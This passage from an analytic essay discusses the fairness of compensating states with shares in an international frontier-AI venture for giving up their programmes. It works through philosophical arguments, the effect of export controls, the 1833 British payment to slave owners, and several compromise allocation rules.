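Caney objects that grandfathering rewards rich polluters and harms poor people who did not pollute. Knight quotes him as saying that the rule "seems perverse". If frontier AI is dangerous, the renunciation key has the same fault, because a state that took greater risks with other people's lives would usually own more of the venture.

One reply is that most citizens of these states did not choose to take the risks. Knight argues that individuals, apart from a few such as presidents and prime ministers, are not responsible for what their countries do. It would be unfair to impoverish a country's citizens because its companies built too many data centres. But this only shows that citizens should not suffer a punishing loss, not that they should own most of the venture.

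Ignorance is a weaker excuse for AI than for early industry. Nobody running the first steam engines knew about climate change, but leading AI developers have kept building their technology while warning of its dangers. Knight discusses an argument by the philosopher Axel Gosseries that countries should have known from about 1995 that their emissions were too high, so they deserve no compensation for cutting what they emitted after that. AI negotiators could similarly refuse credit for capability that states added after the danger became clear, but they would probably disagree about when that was.

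Gosseries also points out that men can't claim compensation from women for losing unfair advantages at work. Knight agrees, but notes that some men lose more than others when the advantages end, and might have a claim on the men who lose less. Similarly, a state that closes a large AI programme could claim compensation from other states with frontier programmes, but not from states that never had one. The basic formula compensates states partly at the expense of those that never built frontier AI, because it gives them no shares. To avoid this, the parties would have to set aside some shares for those states before applying the key.

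### States that never built

If shares are meant only to compensate states for what they give up, it seems right to give none to a state that gives up nothing. Suppose two equally rich states each had $100 billion, and one spent it on frontier AI and the other on hospitals. If the first closes its programme and receives shares, the second may feel that it should have spent the money on AI instead. But the second state still has its hospitals, while the first has given up most of what it bought.

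This reply is less convincing if the second state held back because it thought frontier AI was too dangerous. That state would have spared other countries a risk without asking for payment. That motive would be hard to reward, because a state that could never have afforded a programme might also claim to have held back on principle.

States that were too poor to build frontier AI have a better argument, based on what the agreement does to them. They promise never to build it, and the venture becomes the only source. Bovens discusses a case from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick in which several people own wells in a desert and all but one of the wells run dry. The owner of the last well can't charge whatever he likes, even though he acquired it fairly, unless perhaps it survived because he looked after it better than the others did. Bovens takes this to show that fair ownership can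 lapse if it later leaves other people much worse off.

The members of the AI venture deliberately make it the only source of frontier AI by agreeing to close other programmes and stop anyone starting new ones. Every state bound by that ban therefore has some claim on the venture's profits or products, whether or not it could have built a programme of its own. Basing claims on the ban also avoids having to guess at each state's latent capability.

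### Paying for strength

The political philosopher John Rawls denied that a division based on people's power to threaten one another could be a conception of justice. He imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, so that nobody could use their strength to get better terms. The renunciation key seems to be a division based on threat power, since the states that could do the most damage by refusing to join get the most.

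A state's shares under this key don't quite match its power to threaten others, though. A state with a small, reckless programme might frighten everyone and still receive few shares, because it has little to give up. The key becomes a reward for threats when its defenders argue that the leader must have a large share because it will otherwise refuse to join.

Rawls's method might allow paying states by what they give up. Suppose a poor state can have 2% of a $1.2 trillion venture that includes the leading AI state, or 10% of a $200 billion venture without it. The first stake is worth $24 billion and the second $20 billion, and the poor state is also safer if the leader joins. Negotiators who didn't know which state they represented could reasonably prefer the first venture, even though most of the money goes to the leader.

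But the need to get the leader to join would justify giving it only enough to make it join, which may be more or less than the key provides. It would not show that the leader deserves the money. The leader could accept a smaller share and leave more for the poor state, and the others have to pay only because it refuses.

### When other states hold capability down

Export controls make it much more doubtful that the key is fair. Suppose A's controls stop B from buying 200,000 H100-equivalents, so B has only 300,000 to give up instead of 500,000.

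| What happened to the chips | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's controls kept them from B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B buys them, and A gives up as much as before | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| B buys them instead of A | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Under the controls, B loses 12 to 20 percentage points and A gains at least 10. The third row applies when chips are scarce and A's companies buy whatever B's companies can't.

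China is in roughly B's position. Kok, Yew and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) that the American restrictions of November 2026 will probably slow the development of Chinese models, and that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. None of this lost capacity would count under the key. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that the curbs reduce short-term access to chips but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. An early count would therefore measure China's capability after the controls had reduced it but before China's own factories had made up the difference.

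The United States could reply that China can't give up chips it never had. It could also argue that the controls legitimately protected US security, and that compensating China for them would defeat their purpose. The first point is correct if the allocation key counts only present losses. The second depends on whether the controls were justified, which the two governments are unlikely to agree on.

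The parties may not need to decide whether export controls on China are justified. Even if they are, a state should not gain ownership by imposing them, because it could then tighten them just before capability is measured. The parties could set the baseline before the most recent controls, or promise that no control imposed after talks began would affect anyone's share. Correcting for older controls would require forecasting what China would otherwise have bought, which raises all the problems of measuring latent capability. A negotiated fixed addition to China's share would be less exact, but probably easier to agree on.

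American allies have a different complaint. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign nationals inside it. An official said the department acted after another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington replied that there was "zero chance".

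Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department lifted the controls about three weeks later but said it could reimpose them. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies.

The order did not reduce the compute that allies owned, so it would not have changed their shares. But many of their hospitals, companies and researchers had reasonably planned on using American models, and they lost access without notice. If expectations formed under earlier rules deserve respect, these users have a claim as well as the companies that built the models, but the key counts only the companies' claim. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly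 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A key based on compute would therefore give the allies small shares in a venture whose largest owner might be the government that cut them off.

### Britain's payment to slave owners

In 1833, the British Parliament passed a law abolishing slavery in most of the empire and compensating the slave owners. Commissioners based each owner's payment on the number of people the owner claimed to own and the value the commissioners assigned to them. As under the renunciation key, a larger holding earned a larger payment. The people who had been enslaved received nothing, and many had to keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices".

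Compensating slave owners helped to get abolition passed, because they and their allies had enough influence to obstruct it, but that does not mean they had a right to the money. One of Knight's referees compares a slave owner who loses the income from slavery to a thief who loses his loot. Neither has a claim to get it back. Parliament may have had good reason to pay if the alternative was more years of slavery, but the owners did not deserve the money, and the people who had been enslaved received none.

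An AI agreement could avoid part of this injustice by stating openly that the shares are an inducement to stop and do not recognise any right to build dangerous AI. When Parliament called its payment to slave owners compensation for lost property, it implied that one person could rightfully own another. An AI agreement could also provide for the people the programmes had put at risk, which Parliament failed to do for the people it freed.

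But the comparison fails in an important way. Every slave owner wronged the people he held, while a company that buys chips and trains a model does not necessarily wrong anybody by doing so, and the same chips may help doctors or translate books. A state that closes such a programme is more like the owner of a lawful factory who later learns that its fumes are dangerous. The state loses something it was mostly entitled to have, so it has at least some claim to compensation.

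The comparison is closer if a government knows its programme could kill many people in other countries and continues anyway. Paying it to stop would then resemble what Bovens calls making concessions to the Mafia, which nobody considers fair but may be better than a bloodbath.

### Compromises

The parties could make the key fairer without abandoning it. Suppose a fourth state, E, never built frontier AI. A has 20% of the four states' combined population, B has 40%, C has 10% and E has 30%. This table shows who would receive the profits under several rules.

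| Rule | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key divides everything | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Key divides half, population divides half | 40% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Separate fund of 10% for abstainers | 54% | 27% | 9% | 10% |
| Key at first, population after ten years | 60%, then 20% | 30%, then 40% | 10% | 0%, then 30% |

Using the key for only half the equity resembles Knight's view that past use should count for something but not everything. It gives E a stake and halves the effect of export controls on B's share. A's share of the equity is still twice its share of the population, so the complaint that the key rewards building dangerous AI still partly applies. A also receives a third less than it would under the key alone, and the remaining share may be too small to persuade it to join.

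A temporary payment fits several of the arguments better than a permanent one. People who lose their jobs or investments need help while they adjust, but that need doesn't extend to their grandchildren. Bovens similarly argues that the well owner's hard work does little to justify the profits of an heir who spends his time surfing. *The Weight of Legitimate Expectations in a Just Climate Transition* argues that the justification for respecting expectations can weaken over time, and that changed circumstances can override those expectations.

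Expiry can cost the leader much more than it appears to. Suppose A's share falls by four points a year, from 60% in the first year to 24% in the tenth, and is 20% after that. A owns an average of 42% over the ten years, but if the venture's profits double every year, most of the money arrives near the end and A receives only about 28% of the total. A would probably ask for a slower decline or a cash payment at the start. E would have to wait for its money and trust the larger owners not to cancel the transfer. Expiring shares also leave the venture with less to take back from a state that cheats, unless it can also take back the shares that replace them.

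Separating profits from votes deals with a different unfairness, because a state may deserve compensation for closing its programme without deserving authority over everyone else. If A received 60% of the profits but each of the four states had one vote, E could help decide how the venture trained and released its models even though it received no dividends. This would be the best protection against another sudden loss of access, provided that A's government couldn't ignore the votes. However, E would still be poor, and B would still lose income because of A's export controls.

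Existing plans mostly give votes to the founders or the main contributors. Leicht proposes that outer members of his coalition could pay for guaranteed access but should not have full voting rights, so that decisions don't take too long. Forethought's plan limits board seats to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Forethought concedes that the choice of founding members is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control.

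A separate fund for abstainers is the most direct way to compensate states that never built frontier AI, and it takes relatively little from the leader. In the example, A loses only six points. Not all of the compensation has to be dividends. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistributing economic gains with technology transfer, help in building local capacity and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Forethought's proposal reserves a flat pool of equity for states in good standing, and also offers them cheap but restricted access to models and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. For a country with few engineers or data centres, reliable access and training might be worth more than a tiny dividend.

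However, the fund does not change the builders' shares relative to one another. B gets no correction for export controls, and A still receives twice as much as B. The fund can also leave small builders worse off than abstainers. If another state joined and gave up 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would get about 0.9% of the venture from the key, while E would get 10% from the fund for giving up nothing. The small builder would do better by scrapping its chips before the count and calling itself an abstainer. The parties could prevent this by paying the fund to every state by population, including the builders, and dividing the rest by the key.
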